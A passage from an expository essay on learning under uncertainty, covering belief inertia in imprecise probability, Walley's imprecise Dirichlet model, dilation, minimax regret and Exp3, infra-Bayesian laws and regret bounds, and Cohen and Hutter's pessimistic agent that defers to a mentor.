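Philosophers call this failure to learn *belief inertia*. It troubles those who hold that beliefs should reflect only the evidence, because this principle seems to require a credal set containing every distribution consistent with the evidence. James Joyce holds this view and accepts the inertia. Vallinder explains in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that Joyce thinks someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias also knows nothing about how flips should change their opinion of it. On this view, even 500 heads in 1,000 flips should leave their probability interval at 0 to 1.

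Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, agrees about the set of all distributions. It includes *anti-inductive* ones, which become almost certain of tails after seeing heads. An agent that takes these seriously has no reason to expect the future to resemble the past, so Bradley thinks it should not learn. But belief inertia can persist after the agent has excluded them. Consider distributions that, after n heads in N flips, give the next head a probability of

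(γλ + n) / (λ + N),

where γ is the initial probability of heads and λ measures stubbornness, as the number of imaginary flips that the initial opinion is worth. Each of these distributions converges to the true frequency. The set of all of them does not, because for any amount of data it contains members too stubborn to have moved far. After 700 heads in 1,000 flips, the member with γ = 0.15 and λ = 10,000 still puts the chance of heads at 0.2.

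Joyce mentions, but does not endorse, a possible remedy of excluding distributions that start very close to 0 or 1. Vallinder proved that this fails. If the initial probability of heads can be anything between 0.1 and 0.9, the interval after any data still covers that whole range. The stubborn member above starts at 0.15, so the restriction does not remove it.

Vallinder's main objection to Joyce is that inertia would spread to almost everything. An agent that admits every distribution compatible with its evidence begins with an interval of 0 to 1 for every proposition that could be true or false. It can narrow the interval by learning the proposition's objective chance, but it must already trust some physics to infer a coin's chance from its symmetry, or already trust an expert to accept the expert's figure. Its intervals for the physics and for the expert's reliability also run from 0 to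 1, so it remains maximally uncertain about everything that its evidence does not logically settle. It can still judge four heads in a row more likely than five, but it cannot make many other ordinary comparisons. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, adds that inertia can make an agent's beliefs depend on whether it became aware of a possibility before or after receiving the evidence.

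One response is to discard any distribution that gave the observed data a probability below some threshold. Vallinder points out that the agent's conclusions can then depend on the order of the evidence, and that the agent may end up discarding every distribution. With a threshold of 1%, for example, an agent that learns of ten coin flips one at a time keeps the fair-coin distribution, which gives each result a probability of one half. The same agent would discard it after learning the whole sequence at once, because the distribution gives that sequence a probability of 1 in 1,024. Another response is to keep all the distributions but give them weights that change with the evidence. After 500 heads in 1,000 flips, the agent could be more confident that the chance of heads is between 0.48 and 0.52 than that it is above 0.6. Vallinder considers this approach promising but undeveloped.

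Bradley's solution is to limit λ. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* argues that under any such solution, the agent must either give almost all evidence too little weight or stop claiming that its beliefs reflect only its evidence. Bradley accepts that evidence does not determine the limit, and argues that the limit expresses how much risk of error the agent will accept to learn. Vallinder also concludes that the choice of credal set may have to be largely subjective, but notes that this removes much of the credal set's advantage over a single subjective prior. Bradley's position is more useful for an agent that has to act, because refusing to choose a limit commits the agent to ignoring all future data.

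### The imprecise Dirichlet model

In 1996 Walley, in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, proposed a credal set that starts in complete ignorance about the next observation and still learns. This *imprecise Dirichlet model* fixes λ at some number s and lets γ take any value between 0 and 1. The probability of a success after n successes in N trials is lowest as γ approaches 0 and highest as it approaches 1, so the interval runs from

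n / (N + s) to (n + s) / (N + s).

The interval's width is s/(N + s), which starts at 1 and falls to one half after s observations. For s = 2, the interval's midpoint is the estimate given by Laplace's rule of succession.

| s | Before any data | After 7 successes in 10 | After 700 successes in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.58 to 0.75 | 0.699 to 0.701 |
| 10 | 0 to 1 | 0.35 to 0.85 | 0.693 to 0.703 |
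| 1,000 | 0 to 1 | 0.01 to 0.997 | 0.35 to 0.85 |
| no limit | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Every row starts with the range 0 to 1, so ignorance about the next observation does not by itself prevent learning. The model can learn because it restricts the probabilities of some other events. All its distributions treat the order of the flips as irrelevant, so none of them gives "one head and one tail in the next two flips" a probability above one half. The set of all distributions, by contrast, allows any probability for that event.

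Walley's main example is a bag of marbles of unknown colours. Six draws have produced one red marble. A Bayesian who lists K possible colours and considers every mixture equally likely gives red a probability of (1 + 1)/(6 + K) on the next draw. This probability is 0.25 if the list is "red" and "not red", and 0.125 if it has ten colours. With s = 2, Walley's interval for the probability of red is 0.125 to 0.375 however the agent divides up the colours.

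The model also lets a cautious agent become bolder. In the earlier choice between a safe action and a risky one, the risky action is worth taking only if the probability of a bad round is below 1/22. Suppose the agent can see whether each round was good or bad even when it takes the safe action. After N good rounds and no bad ones, the highest probability it allows for a bad round is s/(N + s). With s = 2, it takes the risk after 43 good rounds, and with s = 10, after 211, whereas a purely pessimistic agent would not take it after any number of good rounds.

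Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, suggests setting s to 1 or 2. Larger values give weak conclusions, while values near zero make the agent almost certain, after one red marble, that the next will be red. Even s = 2 may be too small for events the agent has never seen. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), which deals with failures that affect several components at once, concludes that s = 2 learns too fast about categories with no recorded cases. For instance, after 98 good rounds and no bad ones, an agent with s = 2 puts the probability of a bad round at 2% or less. If the true probability is 3%, about one agent in twenty will see such a run and reach that false conclusion.

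The model also depends on observations being exact. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) considers a doctor who wants to know how common a disease is and has a test that occasionally gives false positives and false negatives. It proves that the interval for the probability that the next patient is ill stays at 0 to 1 forever, even if the test's error rate is one in a million. The credal set contains priors arbitrarily close to certainty that nobody is ill. One positive result from a perfect test would rule that out, but for any number of positive results from a fallible test, the set contains a prior close enough to certainty that they can all be explained as errors.

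To learn from a fallible test, the agent must also exclude values of γ very near 0 and 1, and so give up its complete initial ignorance. Excluding them does not enable learning when λ has no limit, and is unnecessary when s is fixed and observations are exact. Since almost every real sensor makes errors, this requirement is a serious restriction on Walley's model. Piatti and colleagues conclude that practical models should start from somewhat stronger beliefs.

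### Other reasons why an agent may not learn

An agent with a small credal set can also fail to learn if it believes that the environment may change every round, as with the slot machines that Aryal and colleagues describe. Narrowing its intervals would make the agent less cautious but no more responsive to evidence. To learn, it must assume some connection between rounds, for example that each machine's chance of paying out is fixed or drifts slowly.

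An agent can also fail to learn because its policy never produces the evidence that would change its beliefs. Suppose it uses Walley's model with s = 2 and must choose between a machine that always pays 0.5 and an untried one that pays either 0 or 1. Its interval for the untried machine's expected payoff is 0 to 1, so the worst case is 0, and it stays with the machine it knows and never gets data on the other. If it watched someone else win 70 times in 100 pulls of the new machine, the bottom of the interval would rise to 70/102, or about 0.69, and it would switch.

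Planning ahead does not make the agent try the new machine. Over 1,000 rounds, one trial pull loses at most 0.5 points, while discovering a machine that always pays would gain almost 500. But the maximin rule considers only the worst world, where the new machine never pays and the trial loses points. A smaller s would not help, because the interval for an untried machine is 0 to 1 for every s. The agent needs a way to observe the machine without losing points, some prior reason to think well of it, or a different objective.

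### When a pessimist does better not to look

Even free evidence can harm a pessimist that updates each distribution separately. Suppose a doctor knows that 10% of patients with certain symptoms have tuberculosis and the rest have flu. The doctor loses 1 point for a wrong diagnosis, whichever disease the patient has. The doctor learns which of two neighbourhoods a patient lives in. Tuberculosis may be more common in one of them, but the doctor does not know which, by how much, or how many patients come from each.

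Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, proved that the doctor minimizes worst-case expected loss by ignoring the address. Always diagnosing flu has an expected loss of 0.1 under every distribution in the credal set, because the 10% is the same in all of them. The set also contains a distribution in which address and disease are unrelated. Using the address cannot bring the loss below 0.1 under that distribution, so no rule can have a lower worst-case loss.

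If the doctor instead updates each distribution on the address, the doctor does much worse. Everyone with tuberculosis might live in this patient's neighbourhood and everyone with flu in the other, or the reverse. The chance that this patient has tuberculosis, which was exactly 10%, could now be anything from 0 to 1. The interval widens like this whichever neighbourhood the doctor hears, which is called *dilation*. Under the maximin rule, the doctor then tosses a coin between the two diagnoses and has an expected loss of 0.5.

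As in the earlier example of the ticket on a coin toss, hearing the evidence makes the agent abandon its own best plan. A doctor who foresees this would give up as much as 0.4 points per patient to avoid hearing the address. The statistician I. J. Good proved that a Bayesian never expects to gain by ignoring free information. A pessimist can avoid the loss by sticking to its original plan, or by using an update rule that also accounts for the payoffs the agent would have received after other observations.

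The result holds only if the doctor knows almost nothing about how the observation relates to the disease. If the doctor knows that half the patients come from each neighbourhood, the chance of tuberculosis in either cannot exceed 20%, and the doctor diagnoses flu with or without using the address. If the doctor knows the true rate in each neighbourhood, ignoring the address can only do harm. Grünwald and Halpern also assume that how bad a mistake is does not depend on the observation.

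Ignoring an observation can greatly increase an agent's loss if the observation is informative. Grünwald and Halpern consider an agent that has seen four earlier cases and must predict one of two equally likely outcomes, where one kind of mistake carries a loss of 1 and the other 1.4. If the observation is unrelated to the outcome, a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the possible relationships loses about 0.57 per prediction, because it sees patterns in chance results, while an agent that ignores the observation loses 0.5. If the observation fully determines the outcome, the Bayesian is always right, but the other agent still loses 0.5. Ignoring the observation has the better worst case, but it reduces the loss by only 0.07 when the observation is irrelevant and increases it by 0.5 when the observation is decisive.

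### Minimising the largest regret

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage discussed *minimax regret*, a rule that takes such missed opportunities into account. It chooses the policy whose largest regret, over all allowed environments, is smallest. An environment that never gives any reward does not affect the choice, because every policy has zero regret there.

The rule can give an agent a reason to explore. Suppose one machine gives 0.5 points per round, and a new machine gives a fixed but unknown amount between 0 and 1. An agent that never tries the new machine is sure of 500 points over 1,000 rounds, but its regret is 500 if the new machine gives 1 point per round. Trying the new machine once and then keeping to the better one lowers the guaranteed total to 499.5 points, but it also lowers the largest possible regret to 0.5.

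The exchange is less attractive when mistakes do serious harm. Suppose the agent must choose between the safe action and the risky one, knowing nothing about the chance of a bad round and with no chance to learn. The safe action has a regret of at most 0.5, and the risky one up to 10.5. An agent that minimizes its maximum regret takes the risky action with probability 1/22. This lowers the maximum regret only from 0.5 to 0.48, but reduces the guaranteed expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.02.

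Exp3, an algorithm that Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in its full form in 2002, keeps regret low even if an adversary chooses the payoffs. There are K slot machines and T rounds, and the adversary fixes every payoff in advance, anywhere between 0 and 1. The algorithm keeps a weight wᵢ for each machine, initially 1, and plays machine i with probability

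pᵢ = (1 − η) · wᵢ / (sum of all weights) + η/K,

where η is a small number that keeps every machine in play. If machine i pays r, the algorithm multiplies wᵢ by exp(ηr / (K · pᵢ)). Dividing by pᵢ corrects for how seldom the algorithm plays a machine. A machine that it plays one time in ten gets ten times the credit for each payoff, so on average the credit equals what the machine would have paid in every round.

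With a suitable η, the expected payoff of Exp3 falls short of the best single machine's by at most

2.63 · √(T · K · ln K).

For two machines, this is about 98 points over 1,000 rounds, or 0.1 a round. Over a million rounds, it is about 3,100 points, or 0.003 a round. The agent has to randomise because, if its choices were predictable, the adversary could set the payoff to 0 on the machine it was about to play and to 1 on the other. The agent would then earn nothing, while the better of the two machines would have a payoff of 1 in at least half of the rounds.

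Exp3 faces the same possible worlds as the pessimist with two slot machines, which was indifferent between all its policies. The adversary can still make every machine pay nothing, so Exp3's guaranteed payoff is no better than that of an agent that always plays the same machine. Exp3 learns because it is designed to limit worst-case regret rather than maximize worst-case payoff. The pessimist's failure to learn therefore depends as much on its payoff target as on its pessimism.

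Exp3's guarantee compares it with the best single machine, not the best policy. If two machines take turns paying 1 while the other pays 0, switching between them could earn 1 every round, but the theorem guarantees an average of only slightly less than one half. The theorem also assumes that choices do not affect later payoffs, so it does not cover worlds with traps.

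## Proofs about agents that learn rules and assume the worst about the rest

Someone who has learned that a hot stove burns can act on that rule while knowing little else about the world. Neither of the agents discussed so far has a simple way to do this, because each of a Bayesian's hypotheses describes its whole environment and a pure pessimist never comes to rely on any rule. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of agents that learn rules about parts of their environment and assume the worst about whatever those rules don't cover. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, writing as Vanessa and Diffractor, proposed it in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. They argue that an agent's guarantees should require only that the world has some simple properties the agent can exploit.

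### Laws and Murphy

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a *law*, which assigns to every situation and action a credal set of probability distributions over what happens next. An imagined adversary called Murphy picks one distribution from the set each time. Murphy knows the agent's whole policy and plans ahead, so it may pick distributions that favor the agent for a while if this will teach the agent something that harms it later.

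*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example with two actions. After action X, the chance of observation 1 is between 17% and 31%. After action Y, observations 2 and 3 are equally likely. If observation 1 is a disaster and the others are harmless, the agent should choose X, which limits the chance of disaster to 31%. After Y, Murphy can make observation 1 certain, because observations 2 and 3 are still equally likely if both have a chance of zero.

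*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) describes a household robot as a possible application. Fixed probabilities work fairly well for the robot's own movements and the objects it handles. But the robot may need a set of probability distributions to describe how people react to its past actions.

The value of a policy π under a law Λ is its value in the worst environment the law allows:

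V(π, Λ) = min V(π, e), taken over every environment e that obeys Λ.

The policy's regret against Λ is the highest value any policy has under Λ, minus V(π, Λ). The agent also has an ordinary prior P over laws, and it maximises

Σ P(Λ) · V(π, Λ), summed over all laws in its hypothesis class.

An agent is a Bayesian if each of its laws allows only one distribution for each situation and action, because then only one environment obeys each law and Murphy has no choice. If the agent instead gives its entire prior to a law that allows every distribution in every situation, the minimum is taken over all environments and the agent is a pure pessimist.

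Several laws can be true at once, such as "every fourth bit is 0" and "every ninth bit is 0". In an online discussion, a reader asked how an agent can justify assigning probabilities to laws when the point of a law is that some things have no known probability. Kosoy replied that the full truth is outside the hypothesis class, but the class probably contains a law that captures part of it. The prior can also be seen as a way to tolerate more regret on complicated laws than on simple ones.

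The prior over laws changes how the agent explores. The pessimist in the earlier example could pull a left machine that always paid 0.01 or a right machine it knew nothing about, and in 1,000 pulls it never tried the right one. Suppose an infra-Bayesian agent gives probability w to the law that the right machine always pays at least 0.9, and 1 − w to the law that it can pay anything from 0 to 1. One possible policy is to pull the right machine until it pays less than 0.9, and then stay with the left one. Under the favourable law, this earns at least 900 points. Under the other law, the worst case is that the first pull pays nothing, for a total of 9.99. Always pulling the left machine earns 10 points under both. The agent therefore prefers to try the right machine if

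w · 900 + (1 − w) · 9.99 > 10,

which is true for any w above about 1 in 89,000. If the right machine pays 1 every time, this agent ends with 1,000 points and the pessimist with 10.

### Why the agent can learn

A class of laws is learnable in the same sense as a class of environments, with regret measured against each law. Matolcsi proves that any class of bandit laws is learnable. A bandit law assigns each action a credal set that stays the same in every round, though Murphy can pick a different distribution from that set each time.

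The proof uses a simple policy in which the agent plays the action with the best average payoff so far and occasionally tries the others, at a rate that falls towards zero but never reaches it. Suppose the true law guarantees an expected payoff of c to an agent that always plays action a. Once the agent has played a often enough, its average payoff from a will almost certainly not be much below c, whatever Murphy does. If it is playing another action, that action's average must be at least as high. Apart from the few exploratory rounds, the agent's overall average therefore comes close to c or exceeds it.

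An adversary therefore gains little by offering bait. Aryal and colleagues' agent never played the first of its two slot machines, because that machine's payouts could be bait. Suppose the second machine pays one point 40% of the time, while the first pays one point 70% of the time for 1,000 pulls and 30% of the time after that. The agent in Matolcsi's proof soon moves to the first machine and stays there for about 3,000 pulls after the change, until its average has fallen to 0.4 points per pull. It then has about 1,600 points from 4,000 pulls, the same as the second machine would have paid. If the first machine had kept paying 70% of the time, the agent would have averaged almost 0.7 points per pull.

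Appel and Kosoy state that an agent with low regret against every law in its class also takes advantage of environments that are not adversarial. Its average reward comes close to or exceeds the highest value that any true law guarantees. If the first machine always pays 70% of the time, one true law is that it pays at least 70% of the time, and low regret against that law requires an average close to 0.7. Aryal and colleagues' agent had only one law, which allowed both machines to change every round, so it had nothing more favourable to learn.

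Kosoy also proved learnability for laws about worlds with finitely many hidden states. The result requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, whatever Murphy does within the law. The earlier theorem about when a Bayesian agent learns its hypothesis class holds for laws too, with the same proof.

### Updating without abandoning the plan

A robust agent that updates each distribution separately may abandon its own best plan when evidence arrives. An infra-Bayesian agent avoids this by keeping two more numbers for each environment. The *scale* λ is the probability that the environment gave to what the agent has observed. The *offset* b is the expected payoff from the courses of events that the observations have ruled out, weighted by how probable they were. The agent then chooses the option with the highest value of

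min [ λ · (expected payoff given the observations) + b ], taken over the environments.

Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate this with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands and says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments and has no probabilities for which. In Copy, the agent gets 1 point if its answer matches the coin and 0 otherwise. In Reverse Heads, the agent gets half a point if the coin lands tails, whatever the agent says. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets 1 point for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

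When the coin lands tails, the agent should say "tails", which helps in Copy and makes no difference in Reverse Heads. When it lands heads, saying "heads" would give an expected total of 1 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads, while saying "tails" would give 0.5 in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse Heads. If the agent cannot randomise, the best plan is to always say "tails", which guarantees an expected total of at least 0.5.

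Now the coin lands heads. If the agent only updated each environment, either answer would be worth 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent would have no reason to follow its plan. The scale and offset give it a reason. Heads had probability ½ in both environments, so λ is ½ in both. The offset is what the agent would have expected from tails, which is ½ · 1 = 0.5 in Copy and ½ · 0.5 = 0.25 in Reverse Heads.

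| Answer after heads | Value in Copy | Value in Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | ½ · 1 + 0.5 = 1 | ½ · 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | ½ · 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | ½ · 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent says "tails", as planned. It then shifts and rescales all the values so that a guaranteed payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a guaranteed payoff of 1 is worth 1. This does not change the order of the options.

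If there is only one environment, the offset adds the same amount to every option and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. Aryal and colleagues checked this with a small implementation, which made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent.

The rule also solves the earlier problem of the coin-toss ticket, which the agent planned to buy whether or not the coin and the ball matched. After hearing "match", an agent that counts what it would have gained after "no match" values buying at 0.1 whatever the urn contains, while refusing has a worst case of −0.2, so it buys the ticket. Sticking to the plan in this way takes extra computation, because the agent has to track what it would have done and earned if events had gone differently.

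### How fast the agent learns

Learnability alone does not tell the agent how long learning will take. Appel and Kosoy prove bounds on the regret after T rounds, when each round's reward is between 0 and 1. The environment may choose from the credal sets in any way, including in response to the agent's past actions. If v is the best reward per round that a law guarantees, the regret against that law is

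T · v − (expected total reward), in the worst environment that obeys the law.

Exp3, the bandit algorithm described earlier, is measured against a more ambitious standard, the best single action in hindsight. Such a standard is unattainable in some problems with many steps per episode. Appel and Kosoy cite a proof that regret against the best policy in hindsight can grow exponentially with episode length.

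Their algorithm makes forecasts with an artificial betting market. Each law has a bettor that makes money on average if the law is true and the forecasts contradict it. Another, pessimistic bettor makes money if the forecasts predict more reward than the agent receives. The algorithm sets the forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can keep winning forever, so the forecasts cannot keep contradicting a true law or overestimating the reward.

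The pessimistic bettor is needed because a forecast can be consistent with a true law and still be too optimistic. For example, if the law is that a machine pays at least 0.7, and it actually pays 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 is consistent with the law but too high.

For a finite class of N laws and a finite number of possible observations, the total forecasting error against a true law is at most

ln(2N/δ), with probability at least 1 − δ,

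however many rounds there are. The error in a single round, a squared distance between the forecast and the law's credal set, is between 0 and 1. With a million laws and δ = 0.001, the total is at most about 21. A thousand times as many laws would add only about 7. The bound on excess optimism does grow with time, but only as √T. For the same δ, it is about 5,400 points over a million rounds, or 0.005 a round.

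Good forecasts are not enough if the agent cannot find out what it needs to know without losing a lot of reward. Appel and Kosoy measure this difficulty with a *decision-estimation coefficient*, d(ε). This is roughly the regret per round that the agent must accept against laws that its forecasts, with an error of about ε, cannot yet rule out. Their general bound on total regret is

2T · d(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T),

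where β is the bound on total forecasting error and α the bound on excess optimism. If d(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and α and β grow slowly enough, then the average regret goes to zero at a rate that is a power of T. If d(ε) shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve such a rate. The theory is less exact between these cases. When d(ε) is proportional to √ε, for instance, the upper bound grows as T^(3/4), leaving out the forecasting terms, and the lower bound only as T^(1/2).

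One of the theory's two applications is robust linear bandits, where the laws are linear constraints on the probabilities of observations. The regret bound grows in proportion to Z · √T, ignoring logarithms, where Z is the number of dimensions of the hypothesis class. Kosoy's previous bound grew with Z². The new bound does not depend on the number of actions, but it contains factors that depend on the geometry of the constraints and can be large.

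The other problem consists of episodes of H steps in a world with S visible states and A actions. After T episodes, the regret is of order

H · √(S³ · A · T), again ignoring logarithms.

The best previous bound grew as T^(2/3). The new bound holds only if each episode starts afresh and if, under at least one behaviour the law allows, the expected reward from any point to the end of the episode is at most 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps gives an average regret of 0.63 per episode after a million episodes and 0.06 after 100 million. Since an episode is worth about 1, the guarantee means little until the agent has experienced a huge number of episodes. The algorithm is also computationally inefficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one can achieve regret that grows as √T.

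### The square-free sequence

These bounds apply only to environments that obey some law in the class, but a law that describes only part of a pattern can be enough to prevent a serious mistake. In Matolcsi's example, the agent loses 10 points whenever it observes a 1, and it loses 1 more point by playing action Y than by playing action X. The observations do not depend on the actions, so the agent should always play X. The observation is 1 at every *square-free* position, meaning one not divisible by any square larger than 1, and 0 everywhere else. About 60.8% of the observations are 1s.

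Suppose each of a learner's hypotheses fully describes a world with a finite number of hidden states. As with the alternating sequence earlier, the learner can have low regret under every hypothesis and still play Y for as long as this sequence continues.

An infra-Bayesian agent can also have the law that every position divisible by 4 or 9 contains a 0, with Murphy free to choose the rest. Murphy can show a 1 at the other two thirds of positions, and an agent that always plays X then loses an average of 6.67 points a round. Against the policy that plays Y during the square-free sequence, Murphy does better by producing that sequence. The agent then loses 6.08 points a round from the observations and 1 more from playing Y, for a total of 7.08. The flawed policy therefore has a regret of 0.41 points a round against this law, so an agent with low regret against the law cannot have the flaw.

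A slightly vaguer law would not have ruled out the flawed policy. If the law fixed only every fourth position, Murphy could show a 1 at three quarters of all positions, and the agent would lose 7.5 points a round. The agent would lose only 7.08 if Murphy tricked it into playing Y, so Murphy would have no reason to do that, and the flawed policy would have no extra regret. Low regret against a true law rules out a mistake only if the mistake loses the agent more points than its unexplained good luck saves. That luck is the worst loss the law allows minus the loss the agent would have had without the mistake. Here it is worth 0.59 points a round under the more detailed law and 1.42 under the vaguer one, while the mistake loses the agent 1 point a round.

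*A very non-technical introduction to infra-Bayesianism* (Matolcsi, 2023) describes a version in which the agent guesses each digit of the square-free sequence. Under the law that every fourth digit is 0, Murphy can make all the other guesses wrong, so the agent can guarantee being right only a quarter of the time. An agent with low regret against this law must guess at least about a quarter of all digits correctly, but these need not include the fourth digits. It could guess 1 every time, which is right 61% of the time and wrong on every fourth digit. Matolcsi would have preferred a proof that the agent learns the fourth digits. Kosoy replied that the agent's overall success is what matters, and that a wrong guess at one position might make other digits easier to guess.

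### The hot stove

Matolcsi also describes an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand but has no laws about anything else. On a rainy day, it leaves the stove alone, since the world is as bad as it expected. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket. Together, these are worth more to it than avoiding a burn, so Murphy cannot have arranged them merely to trick it into touching the stove. None of the agent's laws explains such good luck. Having low regret then doesn't constrain what it does next, and it may touch the stove to celebrate.

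Matolcsi concedes that the story is somewhat unfair. If the agent knows laws that explain most of the good events, the remaining luck is worth less to it than avoiding a burn, so it won't touch the stove.

Kosoy objected that an agent touches the stove to explore, which any learner must do. People who played with chemicals may once have looked just as foolish, but their experiments led to fertilisers and medicines. Matolcsi answered that this agent has already burned its hand many times, and that good weather should not cancel what it has learned about stoves. Kosoy agreed that a regret bound does not rule out such behaviour, but expected natural learning algorithms to touch the stove only if some law that still seemed plausible made it worthwhile.

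Kosoy then looked for a stricter requirement and tested it on a smaller example. The agent loses 1 point when it observes q and nothing when it observes p, and it loses 0.1 points more by playing action b than by playing action a. If the law places no constraints on the environment, Murphy always shows q, and the agent can do no better than always playing a. But a patient agent does equally well with a policy that plays b whenever it has seen p, because Murphy would have to show p to make it play b, saving the agent 1 point and losing it only 0.1.

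The stricter requirement was that the policy should still be optimal if the environment contains a little random noise. Noise would sometimes produce a p, and playing b would then be a real loss. This excludes the odd policy in the example, but Kosoy concluded that the requirement does not work in general. There may be another true law under which playing b causes p to appear, and there may be no single policy that is optimal under both laws. Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with rich enough hypotheses may sometimes have to touch the stove, because it can never fully rule out that touching it does some good.

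This is a good defence of occasional tests, but the agent can also burn its hand every day without violating any regret bound, as long as its unexplained luck gains it more each day than the burn loses.

### How much the laws must explain

A possible solution is to use laws such as "the stove always burns, and everything else loses the agent at most c points a round on average", with one law for each value of c. The agent could then treat good luck as evidence that c is low. Matolcsi considers this the best proposal so far but sees no way to define the average. If the law averages over a fixed period, such as by requiring at least 35 good observations in every 100, it fails in a world where good and bad runs keep getting longer, as in the earlier coin sequence.

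Averaging over the agent's whole life makes the law depend on how patient the agent is, and such laws can make learning impossible. Suppose that, under one law, the stove burns the agent for half of the agent's effective lifetime and then turns things to gold. An agent with an effective lifetime of a million rounds would have to burn itself about 500,000 times to test this. If the number of burns were fixed at 10,000, a patient enough agent could test the law in a small fraction of its lifetime.

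A strange prior can also mislead an infra-Bayesian agent. In the earlier Morse-code example, the agent can keep acting on the false promises if its prior favours laws that force Murphy to send such messages and keep the promises. It reasons that Murphy would have done more harm if free to choose the observations, so something must be forcing Murphy to send the messages. Matolcsi suggests that a prior favouring simple laws might prevent this, but notes that a similar prior might also help a Bayesian agent.

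Matolcsi concludes that infra-Bayesianism improves on a theory that works only when the agent has a full model of its environment, but probably still needs a very broad class of very detailed laws. It is unclear how detailed these laws must be, or whether they would fit into an agent much smaller than its environment. Kosoy is more optimistic about finding a prior that is both rich and practical to compute, because simple deep learning algorithms have proved capable in many fields. An agent could also represent laws as symbols and reason about them, as people seem to do, which would let it consider many more laws.

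A more basic objection is that no sensible agent plans for the worst case. A reader pointed out to Kosoy that one might have a fatal stroke in the next few seconds, but nobody chooses policies on that basis. Kosoy replied that the agent assumes the worst only about what is both unknown and unknowable. One of its laws can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent would learn that law and plan accordingly.

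The example with the left and right slot machines supports Kosoy's reply, since one favourable law with a tiny prior probability is enough to make the agent explore. But the reply assumes that the agent's set of laws includes the right one and that the agent can learn it. Matolcsi questions whether a practical set of laws will explain enough of the agent's good luck. The regret bounds do not answer this, because they are proved for a given set of laws.

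### Traps

Infra-Bayesianism does not solve the problem of traps. Every ordinary environment is also a law that leaves Murphy no choice, so the earlier heaven-and-hell pair is also a pair of laws that no agent can learn. The learnability theorems exclude such cases by assuming that the agent can always recover, or that the same guarantee is available again in every round or episode. Matolcsi treats traps as a separate problem outside the theory's scope. An agent that plans for the worst case among all the models it still finds plausible can avoid some traps, but the proofs for such agents again assume realizability.

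In the slot machine example, the agent tried the right machine because a bad first pull could cost it only 0.01 points. Suppose that pulling the right machine might also end all future payments from both machines. The worst case for trying it is then a total of 0 instead of 9.99, and the agent will try it only if

w · 900 > 10,

so the favourable law now needs a probability of more than 1 in 90 instead of 1 in 89,000. If the agent tries the machine and it is a trap, the agent loses everything. If it never tries the machine and the favourable law is true, it misses at least 890 points. The agent's choice depends entirely on the probability it happened to start with, and no regret bound protects it from either mistake.

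## Proofs about agents that fear only plausible models

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that plans for the worst case among the world-models it still finds plausible, and leaves unfamiliar actions to a trusted mentor. They proved that in the long run, the agent does at least about as well as the mentor would. They also proved that if it is pessimistic enough, it will probably never cause an event that has not happened before.

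### Which models the agent keeps

The agent has a countable list of world-models and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. Before each action, it ranks the models by posterior probability and keeps the top ones until their combined probability exceeds a fixed level β. It then chooses the policy with the highest value of

min V(π, e), taken over every model e it has kept,

where V is the expected future reward, discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. When β is close to 0, the agent keeps only its most probable model. The closer β is to 1, the more improbable the models that can affect its choice.

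Suppose the agent can repeat a familiar action or take a new one, and has four models. Under model D, taking the new action once ends all reward forever.

| Model | Probability | Value of the familiar action | Value of the new action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 |

A Bayesian agent averages over all four models, values the new action at 0.78 and the familiar one at 0.49, and takes the new one. With β = 0.9, the pessimistic agent keeps A, B and C, which have a combined probability of 0.96. The new action is worth at least 0.6 under all three, so this agent also takes it. With β = 0.97, it must also keep D. The new action's worst case is now 0, so the agent repeats the familiar one, which is worth at least 0.4.

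The agent's behaviour changes abruptly. With β = 0.97, it ignores model D while D's probability is below 3%. Once D's probability reaches 3%, D alone determines the value of the new action.

### What the mentor adds

On its own, the agent with β = 0.97 would never take the new action, so it would never learn whether model D is true. The mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe, explores instead. At each step, the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor's policy from its posterior, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever the agent's worst-case value is 0.

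In the example, suppose the agent is sure the mentor would take the new action, and the random amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The agent then asks the mentor about 20% of the time. If the mentor takes the new action and rewards continue, model D is false and the agent begins to take the new action itself. If D is true, the mentor's action leads them both into the trap.

The same rule applies to the earlier heaven-and-hell pair, in which the agent must make an irreversible first move without evidence. If hell gives no reward, both moves have a worst-case value of 0, so the agent leaves the choice to the mentor. This solves the problem only if the mentor knows which move leads to heaven.

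Cohen and Hutter's first theorem states that, with probability 1,

lim inf [ V(agent's policy) − V(mentor's policy) ] ≥ 0,

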